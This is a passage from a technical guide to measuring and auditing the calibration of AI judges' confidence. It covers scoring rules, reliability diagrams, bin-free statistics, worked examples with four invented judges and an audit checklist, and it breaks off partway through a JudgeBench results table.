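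ECE is not aligned with separate yes-or-no decisions under any weighting, because the payoffs of separate decisions add up, while the effect of one prediction on ECE depends on which other predictions share its bin. The same argument applies to the averaged two-bin error, which is truthful, so a truthful measure is not necessarily a good guide to payoffs.

The Brier score and log loss are aligned, since both average over all decision thresholds. But Schneider and colleagues call both weightings "pathological". The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which assumes nothing about users' costs, and log loss emphasizes extreme thresholds, where always choosing the same action would be good enough. The researchers propose weighting thresholds by the costs users are likely to face. In their experiments, only scores weighted this way reliably matched the payoffs from real decisions.

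In the example of the ten graded answers, whether the judge outperforms a constant forecast of 0.6 depends on the user's threshold. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its probability of being correct is above 0.9, because accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of 0.9 and rejecting a correct one incurs a loss of 0.1. The average loss is 0.04 with the judge and 0.06 with the constant forecast, which leads the user to reject everything. If the losses are 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.8 and a user relying on the judge also accepts answer H, the confident mistake. The average loss is then 0.14 with the judge and 0.12 with the constant forecast. An auditor who knows the users' losses learns more from this calculation than from any general score. The Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally, is a reasonable default when the losses are unknown.

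## Reliability diagrams, error bands and cumulative plots

A single calibration score doesn't show where a judge's probabilities are wrong or in which direction. Suppose one judge's probabilities are always 0.15 too high. The judge from earlier sections that uses only 0.62 and 0.78 is also off by 0.15 at both values, but in opposite directions, so both judges have a true calibration error of 0.15. In a reliability diagram, the first judge's curve runs parallel to the diagonal and below it, so subtracting 0.15 from every prediction would fix the error. The second judge's two points lie on opposite sides of the diagonal, so no such shift would help. If a curve lies above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high ones, the predictions are too extreme, which temperature scaling can correct.

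### What the binned diagram hides

A binned diagram usually draws each bin the same way, no matter how few claims it holds. For the ten graded answers in five equal-width bins, the point farthest from the diagonal represents one answer, and the point for the top bin represents four.

A reliability diagram's shape also depends on the bin edges. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and the one with ten bins had a sharp spike near 0.25 that came from a bin with few forecasts. *Calibrate* (2022) found large changes between 8 and 10 bins for a classifier trained on breast cancer data.

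Chidambaram and Ge warn against a common pitfall, drawing a reliability diagram without showing how many predictions fall at each confidence level. They compared histogram binning and isotonic regression as ways to recalibrate their ImageNet classifier. In the binned diagrams, histogram binning looked worse around a confidence of 0.2, but it left almost no predictions there, so the gap hardly mattered. Placing a histogram of the predicted confidences below the diagram keeps readers from giving such gaps too much weight.

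### Consistency bands

Even a calibrated judge's points rarely lie exactly on the diagonal. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, therefore added consistency bars, which show how far the points would stray by chance if the judge were calibrated. A simple version works as follows:

1. Keep the judge's predictions, but replace the real outcomes with simulated ones, making each claim true with its stated probability.
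2. Compute the share of true claims in each bin.
3. Repeat this many times and mark the range that holds the middle 90% of the shares.

For 20 claims with a stated probability of 0.75, the bar runs from 0.60 to 0.90, and for 200 claims it runs from about 0.70 to 0.80. The top bin of the ten graded answers has four answers with a mean stated probability of 0.90, and three of them were correct. A calibrated judge would get three or fewer right 35% of the time.

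*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains that the range applies to each point separately. With ten bins and bars that each cover 90%, a calibrated judge has at least one point outside its bar in about 65% of samples, so a single such point is weak evidence of miscalibration.

Confidence bands surround the estimated curve instead of the diagonal and show where the actual frequencies might lie. Dimitriadis and colleagues provide both kinds of band, and both require the claims to be independent or at least interchangeable. If 50 forecasts all depend on the same election, the bands will be too narrow.

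### The isotonic diagram

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to set the bins. Their CORP diagram plots the rising step curve from isotonic regression, computed with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The algorithm sorts the outcomes by prediction and starts with each outcome as its own group. Whenever a group's average is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and averages their outcomes. It repeats this until no average is lower than the one before it.

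The table shows the algorithm at work on eight invented predictions.

| Stated probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 0.20 and 0.35 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 0.50 to 0.70 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 0.20 to 0.70 | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1 | 1 |

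The last pooling is necessary because 1/3 is lower than the 1/2 before it. Each flat stretch of the final curve is a bin, and its height is the share of true claims in that bin.

The curve also splits the Brier score without the residual that ordinary bins leave. The eight predictions have a Brier score of 0.238. Replacing them with the curve's values lowers the score to 0.150. A constant forecast of the base rate scores 0.250. The miscalibration is therefore 0.238 − 0.150 = 0.088, and the resolution is 0.250 − 0.150 = 0.100.

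This miscalibration term cannot be negative, so noise raises it even for a calibrated judge. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that after isotonic regression, the predictions have zero calibration error on the data used for the fit.

In Niamey, the forecasts of a leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. Splitting the score gave a miscalibration of 0.066, the highest of the four forecasting methods tested, but the model had better resolution than two of the others. The diagram showed that when the model gave a chance of rain between about 40% and 81%, it rained 48% of the time.

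If predictions vary continuously, the curve's typical error shrinks as 1/∛n, the same rate as with the best number of equal-mass bins. If the judge gives only a few distinct values, the error shrinks faster, as 1/√n. In simulations, CORP estimated the actual frequencies more accurately than every binning rule tested, at every sample size. But the simulated forecasts were all calibrated, so the true curve always rose, as the method assumes.

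When the true curve falls, CORP flattens it. For the judge that uses 0.62 and 0.78, the curve is flat at 0.70, so the diagram shows errors of 8 points instead of 15. So a flat stretch can come from a real fall, noise, or predictions that do not separate true claims from false ones.

### Smoothed curves

Błasiok and Nakkiran draw a curve that can fall as well as rise. Its height at each probability is an average of all the outcomes, weighted most heavily toward claims with nearby predictions. The line is thicker where predictions are more common, and a shaded region shows the uncertainty. The SmoothECE value sets the amount of smoothing.

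Smoothing assumes that the actual frequency changes little over the width of the bell curve that sets the weights. It also bends the smoothed curve near 0 and 1. For a calibrated judge with evenly spread predictions, the curve's height at 0 is about 0.8 times the width, so a width of 0.1 gives 0.08 instead of 0. This distortion is small under Błasiok and Nakkiran's rule, which gives a calibrated judge a small width when there are plenty of data. A fixed width can distort the curve more. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) checked a binned diagram against a smoothed curve with a fixed width of 0.1, and the two mostly agreed. At that width, small departures from the diagonal near 0 and 1 would not be evidence of miscalibration.

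### Adding sharpness

None of these curves exposes a judge that always states the base rate, since its only point lies on the diagonal. Chidambaram and Ge therefore surround a smoothed curve with a band whose width at each confidence level is the average loss over all classes minus the part explained by miscalibration. A wide band means poor predictions at that confidence. The band does not show sampling uncertainty, though readers could easily mistake it for an error band.

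The diagram exposed mean replacement, the trick of using a classifier's average accuracy as its confidence on every image. With the Brier score, the band was about 0.275 wide at the classifier's single confidence value. The band also showed that isotonic regression had improved calibration partly by reducing sharpness, which an ordinary diagram cannot show.

For yes-or-no claims, the band adds no information to the curve. If a share c of the claims at some probability are true, the band's width under the Brier score is c(1 − c), which a reader can calculate from the curve. The band is more useful when a model spreads its probability over many classes. Chidambaram and Ge use a fixed smoothing width of 0.05, and their proof that the estimated calibration error converges requires predictions throughout the range. Neither the curve nor the band is reliable where the density plot is close to zero.

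### Cumulative plots

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, avoid both bins and smoothing. They sort the claims by prediction, add up the residuals, and plot the running total

Cₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (yᵢ − pᵢ)

against k/n, the share of claims included so far. The slope between two points is the average residual of the claims between them. The plot rises where the judge's probabilities are too low, falls where they are too high, and stays roughly flat where the judge is calibrated. Its last value is the base rate minus the mean prediction.

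The running totals for the eight predictions above, before division by n, are −0.10, 0.70, 0.35, 0.85, 0.25, −0.45, −0.30 and −0.20. The Kuiper statistic is the highest point of the plot minus the lowest, counting the start at zero. Here it is (0.85 + 0.45)/8 = 0.16. It always equals the largest absolute total residual over any run of consecutive claims, divided by n. Here that run is the two false claims at 0.60 and 0.70. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the plot's greatest distance from zero, here 0.85/8 = 0.11.

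To judge whether a Kuiper statistic is large, the auditor divides it by

σ = (1/n) √( Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) )

For a calibrated judge and a large sample, the ratio averages about 1.60. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (Tygert, 2022) gives a formula for the p-value. Under this formula, a ratio above about 2.50 rejects calibration at the 5% level. The eight predictions have a ratio of 1.10 and a p-value of about 0.87, although the formula is only a rough guide for such a small sample.

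A cumulative plot has no bins, so nobody can adjust the result by choosing different ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes this as an advantage for checking regulatory compliance. The plot can also reveal patterns that bins hide. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) reports an abrupt change in calibration that was clear in the cumulative plot but hard to notice in ordinary diagrams.

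Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that with enough data, the cumulative statistics separate any miscalibrated judge from a calibrated one. Binned errors can fail to do so if the number of claims per bin stays limited as the data grow. An evaluator can avoid this by increasing the number of bins more slowly than the number of claims.

The Kuiper statistic works best against errors that keep the same sign over a long range. With 2,000 evenly spread predictions, all 0.05 too high, the ratio is at least about 5.5, so the test would almost always detect the problem. RankECE detected it only 15% of the time. The Kuiper statistic works poorly against errors that alternate between −0.2 and 0.2 for 25 cycles, because each rise or fall of the plot covers only a fiftieth of the predictions. Without noise, the statistic would be 0.2/50 = 0.004, and with 2,000 predictions chance alone produces more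 than three times that. RankECE would easily detect this error, so the two tests complement each other.

AI judges that repeat a few round numbers produce many tied predictions, and the order of the ties can change the Kuiper statistic. Suppose a judge gives 0.5 to ten claims and five are true. The statistic is 0.05 if true and false claims alternate in the list, but 0.25 if all the true ones come first. Earlier work put tied claims in random order, and Tygert describes an alternative without randomization. The p-values also assume independent outcomes. A cumulative plot is harder to read than a reliability diagram, because the reader has to judge slopes and cannot look up how often claims given 0.8 were true.

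### From a curve to a verdict

Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that rational people can often be expected to be miscalibrated. Psychologists often conclude that people are irrationally overconfident when their answers are right less often than their stated confidence implies, and Dorst argues that this conclusion therefore needs more support.

One of his examples is an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws a coin and will toss it ten times. A rational person would be 60% confident that any given toss will land heads, but either all ten will or none will. That person is certain to be miscalibrated because the outcomes are not independent.

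In Dorst's main argument, a tester gives Calvin a quiz, and Calvin is 80% confident in some of his answers. Before marking the quiz, the tester knows nothing relevant that Calvin doesn't, so the tester should defer to whatever confidence Calvin's evidence supports. If that is 80%, the tester should expect about 80% of these answers to be right. If only 60% are, this is evidence that Calvin was overconfident, provided the answers are independent.

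Marking the quiz also shows the tester what share of all Calvin's answers were right, which Calvin did not know when he stated his confidence. If that share is zero, none of his 80% answers are right, however well he reasoned. If it is above zero but lower than expected, the tester should expect a rational Calvin's 80% answers to be right less than 80% of the time. But Dorst argues that the share by itself is little evidence of overconfidence, because it depends on which answers Calvin chose and not on how sure he was of them.

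The hard-easy effect is the finding that people appear overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Dorst simulated a perfectly rational guesser who knows the exact bias of every coin and bets on how each will land. The guesser's average confidence was 72.7% on tests where 60% of the guesses were right, and 77% on tests where 90% were right. The effect appears because the hard tests include those where the guesser was unlucky.

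Dorst then asked about 200 US residents which of two large American cities had more people.

| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (under 75% answered correctly) | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy (over 75% answered correctly) | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

Dorst's simulations explain only part of this. The model of perfect rationality predicted steeper curves than he observed, so the participants fell short of it. Adding random errors to each judgment gave a much better fit, but the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 on a confidence scale that runs only from 0.5 to 1. People who fit this model are rational on average but often far off in a particular case. Even with these errors, only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had 51.5% or fewer correct answers, while participants got 45.2% of the real hard questions right. A third model, in which the evidence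 can be misleading about a whole subject, fitted well, but Dorst chose it after seeing the data and advises caution.

The 12-point gap over all questions is also hard to attribute to luck. The questions came from 190 pairs of cities, and if the pairs were independent, chance would typically move the share of correct answers by no more than about 3 points. Dorst accepts that the pairs probably were not independent, since someone who is wrong about one city may be wrong about others. His defense of the participants therefore depends on the claim that their evidence was misleading, which a calibration curve cannot show.

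Deference is also controversial, because if two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, the tester may have no reason to defer to Calvin. But without deference, it is unclear why miscalibration would be evidence of irrationality at all, so this objection does not support the usual reading of calibration studies. In a 1996 dispute over similar studies, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky held instead that probability judgments ought to be calibrated. On that view miscalibration is itself a fault, though the urn example shows that it can be impossible to avoid.

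Dorst agrees that calibration is a good guide to how wrong past judgments were and how to improve future ones. For an auditor who only wants to know whether people can rely on a judge's probabilities, a curve clearly off the diagonal is still a reason to recalibrate. But the auditor should sort questions by something fixed in advance, such as topic or length, and not into hard and easy by how many the judge got right, because even a perfectly calibrated judge would then tend to look overconfident on the hard ones.

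## Four invented judges under every measure, and the order of an audit

Suppose four judges give probabilities that each of the same 1,000 answers is correct. Half of the answers are to easy questions, and 90% of those are correct. The other half are to hard questions, and 30% of those are correct, so the base rate is 0.6. Judge A gives every answer 0.6. Judge B gives easy answers 0.9 and hard answers 0.3, matching the actual frequencies. Judge C exaggerates the difference between the two groups, and judge D gives hard answers slightly higher probabilities than easy ones. The table treats the frequencies as exact, so it contains no sampling noise.

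| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated for easy answers | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Stated for hard answers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| ECE, 3 equal-width bins | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |
| ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.32 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| Kuiper statistic | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.159 | 0.252 |
| Log loss | 0.673 | 0.468 | 0.554 | 0.699 |
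| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 |

The arithmetic is short:

- **ECE.** C is 0.09 too high on easy answers and 0.10 too low on hard ones, which averages 0.095. D is 0.32 too low on easy answers and 0.32 too high on hard ones. With three bins, both groups fall between 1/3 and 2/3, where the mean prediction and the share correct are both 0.60. With ten bins, the edge at 0.6 separates them.
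- **Smooth error.** Each group holds half of the answers, so C's weighted errors are 0.05 and −0.045. The formula for two values gives (0.05 − 0.045) + 0.79 × 0.045 = 0.041. D's weighted errors are 0.16 and −0.16, which gives 0.04 × 0.16 = 0.006.
- **Kuiper statistic.** D's running total climbs to 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 and returns to zero. C's climbs to 0.05 and falls to 0.005.
- **Brier score.** A scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. B scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7)/2 = 0.15. C and D score 0.15 plus their average squared gap, which is 0.009 for C and 0.102 for D.
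- **Log loss.** C averages 0.470 on easy answers and 0.639 on hard ones. The other values follow in the same way.
- **AUROC.** There are 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. B and C rank 450 × 350 = 157,500 of them correctly and tie on 75,000, so their AUROC is (157,500 + 37,500)/240,000 = 0.8125. D reverses the order and gets 1 − 0.8125.

### Why the rankings disagree

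ECE is zero for both A and B, although only B's probabilities are informative about individual answers. In real data, A would look slightly better. If each answer were correct with probability equal to its group's rate, A's ECE would average 0.010, and B's would be higher, at 0.014, because B's predictions fill two bins.

C has a worse ECE than A but is far more useful. Someone who accepts every answer with a probability above 0.5 gets 500 answers from C, 90% of them correct, but all 1,000 from A, only 60% of them correct. C is also easy to repair by recalibration, while no recalibration map can improve A. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 replaces C's odds with their square roots, which changes 0.99 to 0.91 and 0.2 to 0.33. This lowers its Brier score to 0.151, almost the same as B's.

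C's miscalibration can do harm until someone corrects it, and AUROC does not reveal it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a study of 2 million British patients, their AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776. The model with the higher AUROC overestimated the risk. At a risk threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other model would select 110.

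D ranks answers backwards. Someone who accepts answers that D scores above 0.6 gets the 500 hard ones, of which 350 are wrong. Yet D's ECE with three bins is zero. Its smooth error is also tiny, because changing each prediction by 0.02 would turn D into A, which is calibrated and always predicts 0.6. Ten bins reveal the problem only because 0.6 is a bin edge, and four bins would miss it again.

An audit can avoid these mistakes by taking the following steps in order.

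### Fix the event and the label

The auditor first decides whether the probabilities refer to the answer being correct or to the judge's verdict being right, since the two can give different ECEs. The auditor also decides how to label that event. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, audited thirteen AI judges on eight kinds of task and set a labeling rule for each kind beforehand, such as running the official tests on code. For summaries and one set of factual questions, the rule relied on word overlap with a reference answer. Afrin and Shihab treat those labels as imperfect proxies and don't base firm claims about calibration on them.

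The auditor also needs a rule for responses that contain no usable probability. One of Afrin and Shihab's judges failed to give a readable number 21% of the time, and they recorded those responses as 0.5. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 four-option questions and counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions.

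### Set aside data for recalibration

A recalibration map looks better than it is on the outcomes used to fit it, so the auditor needs separate labels for fitting and testing. Related items, such as several answers to one question, should all go in the same set. Afrin and Shihab tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts how well a map fitted on one works on the other. They found a correlation of 0.25 with separate labels, but shared labels would have inflated it to 0.44.

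The fitting data should also resemble the claims the judge will be used on. Ferrer and Ramos note that a change in the kind of data seems to harm calibration more than it harms resolution.

### Score the judge against the base rate

The main result should be a proper score, because it penalizes both A's lack of information and D's reversed ranking. Its raw value is hard to interpret, so Ferrer and Ramos divide it by the score of a constant base-rate forecast. For the Brier score, this ratio is 1 for A, 0.63 for B, 0.66 for C and 1.05 for D. A ratio above 1 means that the judge is worse than the constant forecast, though recalibration may fix this.

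The ratio can change a comparison when base rates differ. In *ConfidenceBench*, each model rates its own answers, so the base rate is the model's accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. These scores are nearly equal, but constant forecasts at their base rates would have scored 0.143 and 0.208, so the ratios are 0.72 for the model and 0.50 for the human. The benchmark's own baseline is 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and states 25%. Five of the fifteen models did worse, but beating 0.1875 is too easy a test for a model that is usually right.

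### Split the score into calibration and resolution

A and D have similar Brier scores for different reasons. A has no resolution, so only a better judge would help. D has the same resolution as B (0.09) but a miscalibration of 0.102. Recalibration could turn D into B by changing 0.58 to 0.9 and 0.62 to 0.3.

In practice, the auditor estimates miscalibration by calibration loss, using a recalibration map that can decrease as well as increase. Isotonic regression can't fit a decreasing map, so it would change all of D's predictions to 0.6 and estimate D's miscalibration at only 0.012.

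### Add one calibration measure without bins

The estimate from the split depends on the map, so the auditor should add a measure that needs neither a map nor bins. Which measure to add depends on how people will use the probabilities. If they act when a probability passes a threshold, the Kuiper statistic is safer than the smooth error, which is too lenient, as D shows. With 1,000 answers, the ratio of the Kuiper statistic to the standard deviation σ from the previous section would be about 10 for D and 5 for C, and the auditor can reject calibration when the ratio is above about 2.5. One such measure is enough, because an auditor who computes several may be tempted to report the most flattering one.

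### Draw the diagram with bands

The diagram shows where the errors are and in which direction. C's point at 0.2 lies above the diagonal and its point at 0.99 lies below, so its probabilities are too extreme. D's two points lie almost on a vertical line, at heights of 0.90 and 0.30. For 500 claims with a stated probability of 0.58, a 90% consistency band runs only from about 0.54 to 0.62.

A precise curve takes a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases in which the event happened and 200 in which it did not.

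### Repeat the checks by subgroup

Errors of opposite sign can cancel even among claims with the same stated probability. Judge A is perfectly calibrated overall, but its probabilities are 0.30 too low on easy answers and 0.30 too high on hard ones. Bin-free measures can't detect these errors, because they compare outcomes only with the stated probability. Auditors can find them by checking each group separately. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) trains predictors for multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. If medical questions are on the list, for example, users can trust the probabilities on average for those questions.

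Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such groups without a list of candidates. Their method learns to place questions near each other when a model errs on them in the same direction, then averages the errors of neighbors. They applied it to 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, SmoothECE was at least 0.06 higher in the worst region than overall, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. For one model that predicted which of two responses people would prefer, grouping questions by the benchmark's own categories, helpful and harmless, did not reveal the pattern.

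Part of such a gap could be chance, since a region has fewer questions than the whole set and the researchers picked the worse of two regions. But they found the regions using separate training data and report that the regions were stable in several further checks. They tested only base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so the figures may not apply to the models people usually use as judges.

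Checking many groups produces false alarms, just as checking many points of a diagram does. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison, including unreported ones.

### Resample whole clusters

Items are often related, as when ten answers concern the same text. If all ten are always right or wrong together, 1,000 answers give only as much information as 100. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for such groups. The clustered errors were three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. They were 1.9 times as large on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, but only 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

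The auditor can get an interval for any score by resampling:

1. Draw clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the data.
2. Keep all the items in each cluster and recompute the score. If the score uses a recalibration map, resample the fitting data in the same way and refit the map.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

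*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, compared 1,200 pairs of proposals from 200 groups. Resampling whole groups instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of the models. Items can also be related in two ways. The 448 results in Afrin and Shihab's main analysis came from only eight judges and eight tasks, so they resampled both.

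When two judges rate the same items, the auditor should resample the difference between their scores, as Miller also recommends for comparing models. C's Brier score is 0.009 worse than B's. With 1,000 independent answers, the standard error of this difference is 0.0024 if the auditor compares the judges answer by answer, which is small enough to show that B is better. If the auditor treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error is 0.012, which is too large to show this.

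Resampling is less reliable for the calibration error itself. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found that resampled intervals contain the true value too rarely, especially when the error is small. Their method starts from a noise-corrected estimate of the squared error and adds zero to the interval whenever the estimate is small enough to be due to chance.

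### State all settings in advance

The auditor should write down the choices in all these steps before anyone scores the judge. D's ECE is 0 or 0.32 depending on the number of bins, so an auditor who picks the bin count after scoring can reach either verdict.

Minor settings also affect the results. Afrin and Shihab decided beforehand to replace probabilities of 0 and 1 with 0.000001 and 0.999999. Temperature scaling then lowered the judges' log loss by about 3.9 on average. If they had used 0.001 and 0.999 instead, each completely confident mistake would have added half as much to the log loss, and the improvement would have been much smaller.

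### What to drop with only 100 labels

With 100 labels, the auditor should drop the diagram, the subgroup checks and the bin-free measure. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an expected ECE of about 0.10 with ten bins, and subgroup estimates would be noisier still. The auditor should keep the event definition, the proper score, the clustered intervals and the settings chosen in advance.

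For a small dataset, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only two numbers instead of the diagram. One is the calibration intercept, which shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low in general. The other is the calibration slope, which comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the logits of the stated probabilities. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme.

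Even the slope can be imprecise. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports simulations in which the slope's 95% interval was more than 0.5 wide on average when there were about 50 events. With 50 easy and 50 hard answers, B's interval would run from about 0.64 to 1.36. C's would run from 0.32 to 0.69, so C's overconfidence would still be visible. D's slope would be far below zero.

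There is also too little data for a large separate recalibration set, so the auditor should fit only a simple map. Using temperature scaling with sixteen labels from the new task, Afrin and Shihab lowered the Brier score by 0.17 on average, and the score got worse in only 9% of cases. But most of their judges had a lot of room to improve. The average Brier score before recalibration was 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5.

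The usual error bars are also slightly too narrow at this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 independent questions and found that standard 95% intervals for accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from simple resampling also contained it too rarely, as did intervals that allow for clusters when there was little data. For accuracy on independent questions, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions.

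A hundred labels can still be enough to tell whether the judge is better than a constant, which is the most important question. B's Brier score is 0.09 better than A's, with a standard error of about 0.023 on 100 independent answers. B and C differ by 0.009, with a standard error of 0.0075, so the auditor could not tell which is better.

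## Auditing AI systems that grade answers

An AI judge produces text, so an auditor first has to choose how to get a probability from it. There are four common methods:

- Ask the judge to state its confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100.
- Read the probabilities that the model gives to its possible verdicts. If the verdict is "A" or "B" and the model's raw scores (logits) for them are a and b, the probability of A is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).
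- Ask the same question several times with some randomness and take the share of replies that agree with the majority.
- Train a linear probe on the judge's internal activations to estimate whether its verdict is right.

Stated confidence and repeated sampling work with any model. Token probabilities are available only if the provider releases them, and many do not. A probe needs access to the model's internals and a set of labeled verdicts. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute and yields few distinct values, since the majority's share of ten replies to a two-way choice can only be 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1.

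*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared several methods on four text-classification datasets, using the model Qwen3-32B. Compute is relative to asking for the answer alone.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
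| Agreement among four replies | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |

Random numbers had a lower ECE than all three real methods in the table, so an auditor who chose a method by ECE alone would have picked the random numbers, even though their AUROC was no better than guessing.

"Token probability" is also ambiguous when the reply is long. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested four versions on mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B. On the GSM8K problem set, averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave an ECE of 0.053, while averaging them over the final answer gave 0.166. Going from 10 to 30 bins changed each figure by only 0.001. The maximum calibration error of the whole-response version rose from 0.481 to 0.555, which would be expected because that measure depends on a single bin.

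### Why stated numbers pile up

Language models output only a few distinct confidence values. Qwen3-32B gave eight different values on one of the four datasets, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100% in 68% of cases but was right in only 79% of those, which makes its log loss infinite.

Dai and Wang suspect that models often give round numbers because those numbers are common in training text. When they asked models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the replies were still multiples of five, though only 20% of the numbers on that scale are. Using a scale from 0 to 20 instead of the usual 0 to 100 made confidence modestly better at separating right answers from wrong ones for all seven models tested.

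Merdjanovska and colleagues spread out a model's stated confidences by using the probabilities it gave to each digit. Suppose a model writes "95", but it gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The expected number is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 91. This method raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630. The ECE only fell from 0.235 to 0.234, so the clustering on a few values did not cause the miscalibration.

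The extra values help people who set thresholds. On the dataset with eight values, a user who wanted 98% accuracy among the accepted answers had to reject 39.7% of all answers, because no available threshold rejected fewer and still met that target. With the spread-out values, rejecting 28.1% was enough.

Ties can also distort measures that use no bins. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Agreement among replies ranked first of five methods when they joined the points with straight lines, but last when they used steps, which describe the thresholds a user can choose.

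### What counts as the right label

Human graders often disagree, and when they do, the correct probability for an AI judge to report depends on how the auditor combines their labels. Suppose each grader independently has a 60% chance of preferring answer A. The calibrated probability for A is 0.60 if the label is one grader's vote, 0.68 if it is the majority vote of five graders, and about 0.98 if it is the majority vote of 101. A judge calibrated for one of these labels is miscalibrated for the others.

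The auditor should choose the label that matches the judge's use. Single votes are the right label for predicting what the next user will prefer, and the panel's verdicts are right if the judge will replace a panel. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, note that uncertainty about preferences can reflect real ambiguity, while in tasks with a correct answer it should indicate likely mistakes. With single votes, even a perfect judge has a Brier score of 0.24 on the 60% question, so a high score does not necessarily mean the judge is bad.

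Mistaken labels can make a calibrated judge look overconfident at the top of its range, where auditors usually check for overconfidence. If graders mislabel 5% of answers at random, claims that are true 99% of the time will appear true only 94% of the time.

In some work on AI judges, "calibration" instead means mapping a judge's ratings onto the scale that human raters use. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 methods for doing this with ratings from 1 to 5, and 14 of them significantly improved on the raw ratings. The typical rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after the mapping. These methods correct judges that are too strict or too generous, but a corrected rating of 4 is still not a probability. The paper also mentions concurrent work that trains judges to match the spread of graders' labels on each item, which would keep information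 about how much the graders disagree.

### Overconfidence on JudgeBench

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested its 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One response in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The table shows five of the models with stated confidence. The last column is the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy, calculated here for comparison.

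| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.774 | 0.118 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.769 | 0.121 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
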